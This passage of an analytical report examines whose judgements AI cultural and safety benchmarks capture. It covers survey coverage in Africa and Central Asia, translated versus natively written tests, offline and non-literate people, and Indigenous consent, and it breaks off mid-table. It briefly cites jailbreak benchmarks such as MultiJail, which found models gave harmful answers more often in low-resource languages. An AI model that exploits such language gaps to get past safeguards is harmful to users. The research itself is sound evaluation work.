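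Afrobarometer has since grown to 38 countries, which it surveyed in 2024 and 2025. The World Values Survey and CultureLens together include only 13 African countries, so Afrobarometer covers at least 25 of the 41 they miss. A large part of the African gap therefore comes from AI researchers' choice of sources, as they could get recent answers from those countries without paying for new interviews. Afrobarometer hopes to reach up to 40 countries, with almost 80% of the continent's population, in its next round in 2026 and 2027.

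GlobalOpinionQA, PRISM, NormAd and CultureLens don't use Afrobarometer. One reason may be that the survey mainly covers democracy, government and living conditions. A developer could use it to check whether a model accurately describes what Malians think about military rule, but it would be much less useful for finding out whether they think a guest should finish all the food on the plate. Even if the next round reaches all 40 countries, it will leave out 14 other African countries.

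In Central Asia, by contrast, researchers can already get answers from four of the five states through the World Values Survey, but CultureLens has no scenarios for any of them. The Central Asia Barometer, a regional polling organisation, is another possible source. As with Afrobarometer, a developer would first need to check how many of its questions concern personal conduct.

### Facts, customs and values

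More locally relevant test sets would help only if they measured the right thing, and some tests that researchers describe as cultural consist of factual questions. *Do You Know About My Nation?* (Tanwar, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2025) tested models on the dates of wars, the birth years of leaders, and the locations of monuments and national parks. Its dataset, XNationQA, has 49,280 questions, but they cover only 1,760 facts, each tested with four questions in each of seven languages. The dataset covers nine countries, none in Africa or Central Asia.

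It would be fairly easy to add Kazakhstan to such a test. Tanwar and colleagues took their lists of wars, leaders and places from Wikipedia, filled in most of the answers from a related database and translated the questions with software. They could do the same for Kazakhstan without asking any Kazakhs for their opinions. The result would show whether a model can answer questions about Kazakh history, but a model could give every Kazakh president's birth year correctly and still misstate what most Kazakhs think adult children owe their parents.

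Stepanyan and colleagues did involve local people, but asked them about customs and objects. They showed each of the less popular items suggested by a language model to three annotators from the country, and kept it if at least one recognised it as part of the culture. This low threshold is sensible for a regional dish that most people in the country have never tasted, but it would be a poor rule for moral judgements, because an act would count as acceptable if just one person approved of it.

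Safety tests are harder to classify, because deciding what is harmful is partly a value judgement. If local raters decide, their ratings are reference judgements, as in the datasets that Saakyan and colleagues reviewed. If the designers translate a fixed list of dangerous requests, a good score in Kazakh shows that the model can recognise those requests in Kazakh, but not whether Kazakhs would have put the same requests on the list.

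## Does adding a language add its speakers?

Researchers build many multilingual tests by translating English ones, and they rely on translation most for the languages with the least digital text. The number of languages in a test is therefore a poor guide to whose judgements it contains.

### What makes a language low-resource

A low-resource language can have many speakers. Mustafa and Wu (2026), in *Evaluating Multilingual Safety Benchmarks for Low-Resource Languages in the Majority World*, note that researchers commonly class Bengali as low-resource, although it has about 230 million native speakers. They also distinguish between shortages of text, of tests, and of institutions able to build tests. A language with modest amounts of text can still have good tests if someone pays for them.

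In *The State and Fate of Linguistic Diversity and Inclusion in the NLP World*, Joshi and colleagues (2020) introduced a widely used ranking that sorts languages into six classes by how much plain text and labelled data each has. Labelled data is text that people have annotated for training or testing a system. The classes range from the "Winners", which have plenty of both, to the "Left-Behinds", which have almost none of either.

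The ranking depends on text, so a language that nobody writes belongs in the bottom class no matter how many people speak it. Ethnologue, a catalogue of the world's languages, lists just over 7,000 living ones, and roughly 3,000 of them probably have no established written form. Others have an agreed spelling that few speakers use.

To translate a written test into an unwritten language, someone must first decide how to spell the language, and even then hardly any speakers could read the result. They could answer aloud, but 34 of the 37 benchmarks that Mustafa and Wu reviewed use only text. Many speakers can also answer in a second language that they read. Their answers will then probably appear under that language, and researchers who use the data won't know that speakers of the unwritten language took part.

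### An audit of 51 benchmarks

*The State and Fate of Multilingual, Contextual Evaluation in the NLP World*, a Microsoft Research India study by Uppadhyay, Beniwal and colleagues (2026), gives the most detailed count of the evaluation data available for each language. It covers 51 benchmarks containing 242 datasets in 219 languages, or about 3% of living languages. The researchers used a language model, Claude Opus 4.6, to extract each dataset's languages and how it was made, then checked the results by hand. Most of their figures count dataset–language pairs, so a dataset in ten languages counts as ten pairs.

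Of the pairs, 56% are translated from English, 36% were originally written in the language, and the other 8% are partial adaptations. Only 85 of the 242 datasets are translations, but they make up most of the pairs because a translated dataset tends to cover more languages.

The same difference in counting probably explains an apparent conflict with *The Bitter Lesson Learned from 2,000+ Multilingual Benchmarks* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025), which surveyed 2,024 papers and found that 61.4% of benchmarks used no translation. The count of pairs is more informative for someone who speaks a small language, because a translated dataset may be all there is. About 20% of the pairs for Left-Behind languages contain original writing, compared with about 40% for the Winners.

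| Class | Digital data | Languages in the audit | Dataset–language pairs | Pairs per language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left-Behinds (0) | Almost none | 67 | 178 | 2.7 |
| Scraping-Bys (1) | Some text, almost no labelled data | 76 | 641 | 8.4 |
| Hopefuls (2) | A little labelled data | 17 | 347 | 20.4 |
| Rising Stars (3) | Much text, little labelled data | 28 | 486 | 17.4 |
| Underdogs (4) | Much text, a fair amount of labelled data | 21 | 432 | 20.6 |
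| Winners (5) | Much of both | 10 | 360 | 36.0 |

The two lowest classes supply 65% of the languages in the audit, but each language has little test coverage. The Winners have tests in a median of 14 task categories, such as mathematics, coding and summarising, while the 160 languages in the three lowest classes typically have tests in one to three. For the Left-Behinds, more than half the pairs test either translation or simple classification, such as deciding whether a comment is positive or negative.

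Another 48 languages, or 22%, appear in only one dataset, so nobody can check a result in those languages against a second source. (The October version of the paper prints this share as 37%, which matches the 82 languages that an April version found in only one *benchmark*.)

The regional counts that Uppadhyay and colleagues give are even more uneven:

| Region | Languages | Dataset–language pairs | Of which safety |
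|---|---|---|---|
| Europe | 45 | 695 | 51 |
| South Asia | 43 | 636 | 4 |
| Sub-Saharan Africa | 62 | 543 | 18 |
| Southeast Asia | 22 | 211 | 13 |
| East Asia | 6 | 133 | 13 |
| Middle East and North Africa | 14 | 121 | 5 |
| Central Asia | 9 | 60 | 0 |
| Americas | 14 | 23 | 0 |
| Oceania | 2 | 4 | 0 |

The audit seems to group languages by where they come from. Spanish and English almost certainly count towards Europe, which would explain why the Americas have so few pairs. If so, the 23 pairs are a rough measure of the tests that exist for the Indigenous languages of North and South America. Oceania has more than 1,400 living languages, and the audit found tests in two of them.

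South Asia's high count partly reflects which benchmarks the team chose, since about 15 of the 51 are for Indian languages. A team in Nairobi or Almaty might have chosen different benchmarks, but it would still have had trouble finding many for Oceanian languages.

The safety column doesn't match the text of the paper, where Uppadhyay and colleagues put the total at roughly 25 pairs. Their regional chart adds up to 104. The figure of 25 may be a slip, since their percentages imply about that many pairs for the ten Winners alone. Even with the larger total, the same percentages give the 160 low-resource languages in the three lowest classes only about 20 safety pairs between them.

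It is also hard to find out who the annotators were, because only 8 of the 51 benchmarks include any information on their demographics, such as where they were from or how much schooling they had. Researchers created most of the datasets, while community volunteers and paid online workers created few.

### Language tests and value judgements

This audit covers language tasks in general and has no category for values or moral judgement. Its 51 benchmarks don't include GlobalOpinionQA, PRISM or NormAd. It therefore can't show how many speakers of a language have supplied reference judgements, and an estimate based on it could be too high or too low.

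The World Values Survey may include speakers of a language that appears in none of the 51, because its interviewers need a translated questionnaire but no digital text. A language could also appear in fifty datasets without any of its speakers having said what they think is right. Someone can translate a news article into Yoruba, for example, without being asked for her opinion.

The audit can show how much researchers already have to build on. If the only test in a language is a translated reading exercise, there is probably no team of native-speaking annotators ready to write questions about conduct. The safety tests come closest to reference judgements, and the audit found none for Central Asia, the Americas or Oceania.

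Developers also make little use of existing tests. Uppadhyay and colleagues reviewed the documents for 23 recent model releases and found that only four reported any safety testing in several languages. The documents hardly ever mentioned the natively written datasets.

### One question in translation

Suppose an English test of everyday ethics includes a question about whether a woman with comfortable savings did wrong by giving nothing to the poor all year. Most of the American raters regard giving as generous but optional and answer that she didn't, so "not wrong" becomes the correct answer.

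A translator now has to put the story into Bengali. Many Bengali speakers are Muslim, and Islam requires better-off Muslims to give a share of their wealth each year, called zakat, which is separate from voluntary charity. The English phrase covers both. If the translator writes "zakat", the woman in the story has neglected a religious duty, whereas with the ordinary word for charity she has only passed up a chance to be kind. The answer in the key is "not wrong" in either case.

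The translator may well notice the problem, but her job is to translate the sentence, not to change the answer. She is also unlike most Bengali speakers, since she reads English well and has probably had more schooling. A second bilingual can check that the Bengali sounds natural, but the item can pass every such check without anyone asking a Bengali speaker who knows no English what he thinks of the woman.

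A model that answers "not wrong" in Bengali will then get full marks for agreeing with Americans. It might even have memorized the answer from the English version. Earlier studies that Uppadhyay and colleagues discuss found that models trained on an English test also scored higher on its translations.

The World Values Survey also translates its questions, but its interviewers then put them to local people, who answer them. If a test's creators translate the answers as well as the questions, the test contains no answers from speakers of the new language.

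Translating an English test also doesn't add questions missing from the original. BengaliMoralBench, a test that Mustafa and Wu describe, includes scenarios about zakat and about etiquette during load-shedding (planned power cuts). IndoSafety, a safety test for Indonesia, has seven categories of harm specific to the country, including misinterpretation of Pancasila, its official philosophy. An English ethics test is unlikely to cover any of these subjects.

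Adapting a dataset's details to a language doesn't necessarily include its speakers. CultureGuard, a multilingual safety dataset, replaced American social security numbers with Aadhaar, India's identity number, but kept the original list of harms.

### The case for translation

The obvious argument for translation is that it costs less than collecting new data. For MultiJail, a test of whether people can get models to give harmful answers, researchers translated 315 English prompts into nine languages, producing 2,835 new items. AfriHate, a collection of hate speech in 15 African languages, needed more than 20 institutions and outside funding. But careful translation is expensive too. Professionals earned between $19 and $54 an hour to translate and adapt the text for RTP-LX, a toxicity test in 28 languages.

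Comparability is a better argument, I think many researchers would agree, because money can't buy it for natively written tests.

If researchers ask different questions in each language, a difference in scores may come from the questions. Mustafa and Wu cite a competition to detect hate speech, where the best system scored 0.85 out of 1 in Bodo, a language of north-east India, and 0.81 in English. Bodo had the fewest resources of the four languages tested, but its items were also the easiest and its annotators agreed with each other most. MultiJail used the same prompts in each language, and models gave harmful answers about three times as often in low-resource languages, so different questions can't explain that gap.

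Better methods can also remove many translation errors. LinguaSafe, another safety test, combined machine translation with rewriting by a language model and correction by people. This reduced the error rate from 71% to 12% in Bengali and from 36% to 3% in Malay. The procedure improved the wording, but the answer key was still based on Western harm categories.

Keeping a test comparable across languages can mean leaving out local judgements. SafetyBench, a test in Chinese and English, dropped the whole category of sensitive topics because the correct answers to political questions differed systematically between the two languages. This kept the two versions comparable, but it removed the questions on which Chinese and English speakers were most likely to disagree.

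### How much native writing helps

Wu, Wang and colleagues provide the best numerical comparison. They ranked 30 language models by their scores on each of several tests, then compared each ranking with one from Chatbot Arena, a website where users vote for the better of two responses. They measured the match as a correlation, where 1 means the two rankings are identical and 0 means they are unrelated.

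For Chinese users, a machine-translated version of MMLU, an American test of general knowledge, had a correlation of 0.47, and a human-translated version had a correlation of 0.49. CMMLU, which uses questions from Chinese exams, reached 0.68. Starting from Chinese material therefore helped much more than improving the translation.

This is decent evidence that content matters, but it comes from one local test in one very well-resourced language. Translation also worked well for some subjects: in Chinese, a machine-translated science test had a correlation of 0.82, higher than CMMLU's, and mathematics reached 0.86. A mathematics problem has the same answer in every language, so translating it loses little. Moral questions are probably more like the exam questions than the mathematics problems, though Wu, Wang and colleagues didn't test any.

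Mustafa and Wu reviewed 37 benchmarks, 27 of them about safety, and drew the stronger conclusion that natively written tests consistently expose weaknesses that translated ones miss. Some of their evidence is weak. They cite FLAMES, a Chinese test built partly around values such as harmony and benevolence. ChatGPT gave unsafe responses to 53% of its prompts, compared with 1.6% and 3.1% for two other tests. But those two tests are also in Chinese and use simpler prompts, so FLAMES may just be better at tricking models.

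The IndoSafety result is more convincing. Models that seemed safe in formal Indonesian gave unsafe responses much more often in colloquial Indonesian, Javanese, Sundanese and Minangkabau. Of the 27 safety benchmarks, 18 would miss this because they make no allowance for dialects or for mixing languages.

Mustafa and Wu classify 8 of the 37 benchmarks as fully native, 2 as fully translated, 2 as synthetic and 25 as mixtures. These labels are approximate. When a second reviewer rescored 12 of the benchmarks, the two reviewers agreed only slightly more than chance would predict on how native the data was, and they later tightened the definitions. The difference in language focus is clearer, as 9 of the 10 general-ability benchmarks focus on low-resource languages but only 7 of the 27 safety benchmarks do.

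Having native speakers write the test items doesn't guarantee a broad range of speakers either. For AraSafe, 110 native Arabic speakers from eight countries contributed 12,000 prompts, but about two-thirds of the contributors came from Egypt. Thirty Bengali speakers wrote all 3,000 items in BengaliMoralBench. They could draw on local knowledge that translators of an English test wouldn't have been asked for, but 30 people can't show how 230 million disagree about the answers. To get both local knowledge and a broad range of views, a developer could have a small local group write the questions and then ask a much larger sample of speakers to answer them.

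## How do offline and non-literate people drop out?

Surveying a large sample of speakers is cheapest online, but an online survey leaves out people who don't have internet access or can't read the questions. Both groups are large, and they overlap less than one might expect. Household surveys can reach many of these people but miss others, including some whom no census has counted.

### How many people are offline or cannot read

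The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the United Nations agency for digital technologies, estimates in its latest yearly figures that 2 billion people, or 24% of the world's population, are offline (ITU, 2026). Women are more likely to be offline than men (26% against 21%), and rural people are about twice as likely as urban people (37% against 18%). The widest difference is by national income, with 68% of people offline in low-income countries and 7% in high-income ones.

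Internet use a year earlier was similarly uneven across regions. According to ITU's *Almost three-quarters of the population are online* (2025), 36% of people in Africa used the internet, compared with 70% in the Arab States, 77% in Asia and the Pacific, and between 88% and 93% in the Americas, Europe and the Commonwealth of Independent States (a group of former Soviet countries). ITU counts most of North Africa in the Arab States, so its African figure mainly covers countries south of the Sahara.

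Far fewer people are non-literate than offline. UNESCO estimates that 739 million adults lack basic literacy, according to Banerjee's *60 years on, global literacy reaches 88%* (2026). Women make up 63% of them, according to Haber's *UNESCO 60. yılda açıkladı* (2026). The adult literacy rate is 68.5% in sub-Saharan Africa, 76.5% in Central and Southern Asia, and 81.5% in Northern Africa and Western Asia. It is about 95% or higher in Latin America, East and Southeast Asia, Europe and North America. These rates don't separate urban from rural areas.

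Central and Southern Asia has 347 million non-literate people and sub-Saharan Africa has 225 million, together 77% of the world total. The UN DESA page *Advancing inclusive education in a digital world* puts the share in two regions at six in ten, which doesn't fit these counts. In sub-Saharan Africa, the number rose from 196 million in 2015 even though the literacy rate improved, because the population grew faster.

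Nearly all of the 347 million must live in Southern Asia, since the Soviet Union taught almost everyone in its Central Asian republics to read. About nine in ten people are online in the region that includes those republics. That average mostly reflects Russia's large population, though, and the figure for Tajikistan may be much lower. Illiteracy and lack of internet access therefore explain much less of Central Asia's absence from AI datasets than of Africa's.

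### Many offline people can read

Many offline people can read, though researchers sometimes treat "offline" and "non-literate" as the same group. In low-income countries, 63.6% of adults were literate in 2024, according to World Bank data in FRED's *Literacy Rate, Adult Total for Low Income Countries* (2026). ITU puts internet use in these countries at 32%. Even if every internet user can read, about 32% of adults must be literate and offline, which is nearly half of everyone offline.

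This calculation compares a literacy rate for adults with an internet rate for the whole population, including children. Roughly 40% of people in low-income countries are under 15. In the extreme case where none of these children use the internet, an overall rate of 32% means that about 53% of adults are online. At least a tenth of adults would still be offline but able to read. The true figure is probably between a tenth and a third, or higher if some internet users can't read.

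Offline people and non-literate people can drop out for different reasons. A person who has never learned to read can still send voice messages and watch videos on a phone. ITU counts her as an internet user, but she can't complete a written questionnaire without help, though she could answer spoken questions by telephone. A man who reads well but can't afford a phone could fill in a paper form if someone brought him one.

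The literacy figures also understate how many people would struggle with the tasks in AI studies. According to Our World in Data's *Literacy rates among adults* (2026), they show whether people can read simple sentences, but not whether they can fill out a job application or follow health instructions. PRISM's participants had to compare up to four replies from language models, which may be harder than filling out an application. Many people whom UNESCO counts as literate would probably give up or choose a reply without reading all the others.

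### From population to participant

A person has to get past at least seven obstacles before she can supply a reference judgement to a paid online study. Some are rules that bar her from the study or the platform whatever she does. Others are difficulties she could overcome with enough money, time or help.

| Step | Mostly by rule or by difficulty? | How someone drops out |
|---|---|---|
| Connection | Difficulty | There is no signal, or data costs too much |
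| Own device | Difficulty | The only phone belongs to a relative |
| Supported language | Rule | The study has no version in a language she knows |
| Reading | Difficulty | She can't follow the questions without someone to read them aloud |
| Typing | Difficulty | She has little practice, or the phone lacks a keyboard for her script |
| Panel account | Rule | The platform doesn't register people in her country |
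| Payment | Rule | The platform pays through a service she can't use |

Whether a barrier is a rule or a difficulty depends partly on the study. If a platform forbids participants to get help, it in effect has a rule that they must be able to read. A platform open to every country still leaves out people who have never heard of it, but that barrier is a difficulty. The distinction matters because researchers can remove rules by changing the study, but the difficulties may remain.

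Lack of network coverage is no longer the main reason people are offline. Wang and Wang (2026), in *报告称非洲数字化进程有进展 互联网使用鸿沟仍突出*, report figures from GSMA, the trade association of mobile network operators. Mobile broadband covers 92% of Africans, but only 28% use mobile internet on a device of their own. The other 64% have coverage but don't use it on their own device. GSMA attributes this gap mainly to the price of devices, a lack of digital skills, and a shortage of local content and services. In the rest of the world, 66% use mobile internet on their own device, according to Camara (2026), in *Fracture numérique*.

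Data is also expensive. In the least developed countries, ITU puts the median price of a basic mobile data plan at 6.1% of average national income per person, about three times the 2% it describes as a widely recognised affordability target. Someone who pays that much for data may reasonably decide not to use it on a questionnaire.

GSMA's 28% is lower than ITU's 36% partly because ITU also counts people who go online with a shared phone or a computer. The two organisations use different methods and define Africa differently, so the eight-point gap is only a rough guide to how many people share. Sharing affects recruitment because panel operators generally want one person per account. A family of five with one phone will probably supply at most one participant, usually whoever controls the phone.

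Fabio Senne of CETIC, a Brazilian research centre on internet use, argued at a forum that surveys wrongly treat digital access as a trait of individuals (Digital Watch, *Open Forum #29 Advancing Digital Inclusion Through Segmented Monitoring*, 2025). His centre has begun to calculate how many people in a household share each device. Another speaker, Onica Makwakwa, said that rural women in South Africa didn't use digital centres built for them because the opening hours clashed with their daily routines and the women felt unsafe. A researcher looking only at a map of internet access points would have counted these women as connected.

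Language can also discourage people from taking part even when no rule excludes them. Chatbot Arena lets visitors write in any language, but *Whose Facts Count?* (Zahra, Sk. and Chung, 2026) found that 76.3% of prompts in a sample of 600 conversations were in English. The paper compares this with English speakers' 25.9% share of internet users, a figure it attributes to ITU. The gap suggests that allowing every language is not enough to attract the people who speak them. It doesn't show how many people stayed away because of language, since many visitors probably wrote in English as a second language.

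### Why the steps cannot simply be multiplied

Brazil has unusually detailed data on internet access. Senne reported that 90% of Brazilians have basic access, but only 22% have what his centre calls meaningful connectivity, which takes account of their devices, connection quality, costs and digital skills. About 95% of adults in Latin America can read, so if Brazil is typical of the region, literacy removes few of the people who remain:

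| Step in Brazil | Share left |
|---|---|
| Whole population | 100% |
| Has basic internet access | 90% |
| Also reads a simple sentence (using the regional rate) | 85–90% |
| Has a suitable device, a good and affordable connection, and digital skills | At most 22% |
| Has joined a given panel and can receive its payments | Unknown, probably under 1% |

The third row is 90% if everyone who can't read is also offline, and 85% if they are all online.

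Someone with an old phone and a slow connection can still complete a short survey, so between 22% and 90% of Brazilians could take part in an online study in Portuguese, depending on how demanding it is. Women and men have similar basic access but differ by 10% in meaningful connectivity, so a demanding study may lose more women than men even if a simple one doesn't.

The final row is a guess based on size. Even a panel with a million Brazilian members would contain less than half a percent of the population. Most of the people outside it could have joined but didn't. Researchers can advertise to them, but advertising on the platform won't help people who had no way of joining.

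In low-income countries, 57% of people aged 10 and over own a mobile phone, 32% of the population uses the internet and 64% of adults can read. These rates are clearly related. Most people who use the internet probably have a phone and can read a little. If all of them do, 32% of people get through every step. Multiplying the three rates gives only 12%, because it treats owning a phone, being online and reading as unrelated.

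Wealth, schooling and city life tend to help people pass several steps at once, so multiplying the pass rates for each step usually exaggerates how many people drop out. A survey that asks the same people about every step would give a better estimate, because it could count those who pass them all. It would also show who remains. Two countries could each have 20% of their people left, but in one they might be a fairly even mix of men and women, and in the other mostly young urban men.

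Rural people are more likely than urban people to be offline, but Senne noted that most offline Brazilians live in urban areas, because most Brazilians do. A project that looked for offline Brazilians only in remote villages would miss most of them.

### People whom household surveys miss

An interviewer who visits homes and reads questions aloud avoids most of these obstacles, but she still needs a way to choose which homes to visit. Survey organisers commonly start with a census, which divides a country into small areas. They draw some areas at random, giving more populous areas a greater chance, then list the households in each chosen area and draw some of them. The interviewer then selects one adult in each chosen household.

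This method assumes that everyone belongs to a household in a fixed place. People who sleep on the street don't, and survey rules often exclude prisons, barracks, hospitals and workers' hostels. Nomadic herders may belong to a household, but it can be somewhere else during the census and again when the survey team lists households. The Tibetan blindness study had this problem with the herders of Nakchu, even though its staff tried to include them.

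Other people are missed because the lists are old or incomplete. In the ten years after a census, a settlement on the edge of a city may grow from a few huts to several thousand homes. The organisers will then give it too small a chance of selection, or none if they don't know it exists. Even in a selected home, the person who answers the door may not mention a lodger or a domestic worker.

These omissions fall heavily on people online studies also miss. A herder without a phone is missing from the online panel, and if the census didn't count her, she is missing from the household survey too, so combining the two sources doesn't recover her judgements. Researchers also can't use the survey to estimate how many people like her exist, because it includes only people the organisers could find. They need a separate count, perhaps from a clinic or an aid agency that works with herders.

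Some organisers now replace or update old census lists with gridded population maps. These divide a country into small squares, often a kilometre or less across, and estimate how many people live in each. Many maps spread a district's census total over the squares using satellite evidence such as buildings, roads and lights at night. The maps can help a survey team find a settlement that has appeared since the last census.

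The maps spread each district's census total over a finer grid, so if the census missed 5,000 herders, the map misses them too. The map can also put people in the wrong squares. Scattered homes made of earth or thatch may be hard to see from above, while a town is bright and densely built, so a mapmaker may assign too many of a district's people to the town.

Suppose a district has 100,000 people, 40,000 of them in villages, but the map places only 30,000 there. If 30% of villagers and 70% of townspeople approve of some act, the true approval rate is 54%. A survey that follows the map will interview too many townspeople and estimate 58%. Researchers can correct this by weighting only if they later learn the true village population from another source.

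### An uncertain total

ITU has substantially revised even its published estimates of how many people are offline. It first put the number for 2024 at 2.6 billion, but ITU (2025) later lowered this to 2.3 billion. ITU has also lowered its estimate for 2025, from 2.2 billion to 2.1 billion.

Comparing editions can therefore show trends that never happened. ITU (2024) estimated that 38% of Africans were online, while the following year's edition gave 36%. ITU is much more likely to have revised its estimates than to have recorded a real decline. For low-income countries, the figure rose from 23% in the 2025 edition to 32% in the 2026 edition. At the 7.4% annual growth ITU gave for the least developed countries, 23% would have risen only to about 25%. Most of the increase must come from revised data or changes to the World Bank's list of low-income countries.

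The estimates of internet use and literacy also depend on censuses and household surveys, so they leave out the same people. For example, a country might have an official population of 20 million, 60% of whom are offline. If its census missed a million herders, none of whom use the internet, then 13 million people are offline instead of 12 million. Counting the herders would raise the offline share only from 60% to about 62%, but without them the official totals are short by a million people.

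Uncertainty about how many people are offline may distort a national average less than the lack of answers from them. ITU's two editions put the offline share in low-income countries at 77% and 68%. If online and offline people there differ by 40 points on some question, the coverage error is 31 points with the first share and 27 with the second. If they differ by only 10 points, the error is about 8 or 7 points. Researchers who want to know how wrong an online average is would therefore learn more from a few hundred offline people's answers than from a more exact count of offline people.

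## Why are Indigenous and oral-tradition communities absent, and who should decide whether they take part?

Even countries with a good census, regular household surveys and nearly universal internet access can have very little data on what their Indigenous peoples think is right. In countries such as Australia and Canada, this is largely because national samples are too small to describe small groups. A survey of 1,200 people in Canada would include two or three Inuit, who make up about 0.2% of the population, and about 12 members of a people that makes up 1%.

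Twelve is only an average, because interviewers visit a limited number of places. Suppose a survey draws 100 areas at random and interviews 12 people in each, and the community lives only in 1% of areas. The chance that the survey misses all of the community's areas is 0.99 to the power of 100, or about 37%. If it draws one of them, the 12 people interviewed there will be neighbours.

Researchers can combine several surveys to get a larger Indigenous sample, as Grimes, MacCulloch and McKay did for New Zealand in *Indigenous Belief in a Just World* (2015). They used World Values Survey answers from 1998, 2004 and 2011, and 7.7% of their sample identified as Māori. Māori were then roughly 15% of the population (though a smaller share of adults), so the surveys probably reached too few of them. If each survey had about a thousand respondents, the combined sample had about 230 Māori, or about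 77 per survey. Among Māori respondents, 66% thought abortion was never justified, compared with 55% of other respondents. With only 77 Māori, the margin of error on that 11-point difference would have been about 11 points.

Small population size doesn't explain every absence. *Quechua Speech Datasets in Common Voice* (2025) reports that Peru had about 3.8 million Quechua speakers in its 2017 census. That is roughly one person in eight, so a national sample of 1,200 could include about 150 of them if the interviewers speak Quechua. But Quechua has more than 40 varieties, and the same sample would include fewer than 20 of the 474,000 speakers in the Puno region.

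Many people in these communities live outside remote areas and use the internet. Only about 15% of Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander Australians live in remote areas. BetaKit's *How Indigenous technologists are building data sovereignty into AI* describes a gathering in Montréal where participants in an Indigenous training programme presented AI tools they had built. A Māori accountant in Auckland may well belong to an online panel already, but if a dataset records only her country, nobody can tell which answers came from a Māori respondent.

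### Norms without a single answer

A written test item usually has one correct answer for everyone in a country, but the norms that people pass on through ceremony, story and kinship aren't always the same for everyone there.

New Zealand's courts have had to deal with this when applying *tikanga*, which Gray and Smith's *Tikanga Māori as a Relational Framework for Cultural Change* describes as the country's Indigenous system of values, principles and practices. The Supreme Court has confirmed that tikanga is a source of law. But according to *Tikanga and Aotearoa New Zealand law, āke āke āke?*, a commentary by the law firm MinterEllisonRuddWatts, judges will apply it only to the facts of a particular case and won't make abstract declarations about it. They also won't rule that the tikanga of one *iwi* (tribe) prevails over another's.

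A test like NormAd requires the kind of general statement that the judges refuse to make. Suppose an item is about whether a woman acted acceptably when she gave a formal speech at a *pōwhiri*, a welcome ceremony. Many iwi reserve these speeches for men, but some on the East Coast have long allowed certain women to speak. The answer depends on who she is and whose ceremony it is, so an item that specifies only "New Zealand", or even "Māori", has no correct answer.

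Judges have their own reasons for caution, and some tikanga could probably be written as a general rule that nearly all Māori would accept. Naming the iwi and the occasion would fix other items. But more detail won't help if the person answering has no right to share the knowledge. In some communities, certain stories and rules belong to particular families, to elders or to one sex, and telling an outsider would be wrong. A respondent in that position may tick "don't know", which researchers will read as ignorance.

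People can misread the reasons behind a clear survey answer. Grimes and colleagues interpreted the abortion result as a sign that Māori tend to be religious conservatives. Leonie Pihama, a Māori researcher at the University of Waikato, objected in Scoop's *Māori Researcher slams MOTU report as flawed analysis* that people are often thinking about *whakapapa* (descent) and *whāngai* (having relatives raise a child), and that this has nothing to do with religious conservatism. The result can't settle the disagreement, because the researchers adjusted for income, work, sex, age and education but not religion. Tyron Love, a lecturer from the iwi Te Atiawa, told the NZ Herald that a number of Māori researchers would also challenge the survey's forced-choice format. A model could match the 66% figure and still give a Māori user reasons she finds foreign.

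Members of a community also disagree with each other. In *Toward Cultural Alignment* (2026), people from five African communities rated how well AI-generated stories fitted their cultures. Agreement between raters (1 is perfect) was 0.81 for the Hausa stories but only 0.33 for the Xichangana ones. Perhaps the rating task was unclear, but one Xichangana rater's score is not reliable evidence of the community's view.

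### What the existing data can show

Recent work on Indigenous languages has collected more speech and text than judgements about how people should behave. *Quechua Speech Datasets in Common Voice* describes how Puno Quechua joined Mozilla's public collection of recorded speech. *Indigenous Languages Spoken in Argentina* (2025) catalogues text collections and language tasks for Mapuche, Tupí-Guaraní, Quechua and Aymara. These resources could help someone build a spoken questionnaire, but they weren't designed to record what speakers think is right.

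Some Māori researchers want communities to evaluate AI systems directly. Waatea News (2026) reports that Karaitiana Taiuru has developed a framework to help communities judge whether a system fits tikanga and leaves Māori with authority over their data. Ngā Pae o te Māramatanga, a Māori research centre, describes a doctoral project to develop a similar tool for Māori education. This kind of evaluation lets people object to things a questionnaire would probably omit, such as where a company stores their data, but it may not produce a percentage to compare with a model's answer.

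At least one recent preference study names the peoples its Indigenous participants belong to. In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked 20 Malaysians to judge AI responses on subjects such as religion, language and work. The participants included one member each of the Bajau, Kadazan-Dusun, Kayan and Melanau, all peoples of Malaysian Borneo.

The study's format suits questions with several good answers. Participants saw three responses to each prompt, marked each one as acceptable or not, and wrote a short reason, whereas most preference studies would make them choose between the responses. For example, a participant could accept both 1957 and 1963 as the year Malaysia became independent, because Malaya became independent in 1957 and Sabah and Sarawak joined it in the new country of Malaysia in 1963.

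On 79% of the 107 prompts, at least two of the three responses were acceptable to most of their raters. Chua and colleagues call the extra responses "hidden consensus", which a method that keeps only the winner would discard. I don't think the 79% is strong evidence of consensus, because participants accepted 65% of all responses. If they had accepted responses at random at that rate, about 72% of responses would have been accepted by at least two of their three raters, and about 80% of prompts would have had two or more such responses. The participants' written reasons are better evidence that they had real grounds for accepting several answers, though the paper gives only a few examples.

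The study can show even less about the Indigenous participants as a group. Three randomly assigned people judged each prompt. If everyone judged a similar number, about half the prompts had no Indigenous rater, and about 9% had two or more. All 20 participants had registered through an online form, 15 had university degrees, and none named an Indigenous language as their main daily language.

Twenty participants can show that a method is workable or that a view exists. For example, if the Kayan participant rejects a response, then not every Kayan person accepts it. But twenty participants can't show how common a view is, and Chua and colleagues don't claim that they can.

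### Consent from a person and from a people

Each of the Malaysian participants consented as an individual, as research ethics committees usually require. Data protection law also focuses on individuals, so it protects collectively held knowledge poorly, as Obara (2026) points out in *Chadian environmental activist Hindou Oumarou*. An interviewee in The Spinoff's *Reclaiming the future* calls the idea that an individual can own data "a very Pākehā one", meaning one from New Zealanders of European descent.

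Under the principle of *free, prior and informed consent*, an Indigenous people decides as a whole whether to take part. It must be able to decide without pressure, before the work begins and with full information about it. The United Nations Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples includes this principle. Grist's *Data centers are booming. Indigenous leaders want help protecting their lands* reports that Indigenous delegates at a UN meeting called for policies to stop AI from harvesting their knowledge without consent.

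Indigenous groups have written several sets of rules for how their data is handled. The Global Indigenous Data Alliance, an international network, developed the CARE principles in 2019, according to *IKTRACE* (2026). The First Nations Information Governance Centre in Canada developed OCAP, and *From Autonomy to Sovereignty* (2026) sets out its four parts. San leaders in South Africa issued the San Code of Research Ethics in 2017, after research that many San people had found disrespectful. Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster, wrote its own licence for the recordings it holds. The Sámi have ownership and access principles called SODA, which *Data Findability, Governance, and Community Engagement for Māori Research Data Sovereignty* (2026) cites.

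| Rules | Whom they cover | What they would mean for a set of reference judgements |
|---|---|---|
| CARE: Collective Benefit, Authority to Control, Responsibility, Ethics | Indigenous peoples in general | The community benefits from the data and has authority over their use |
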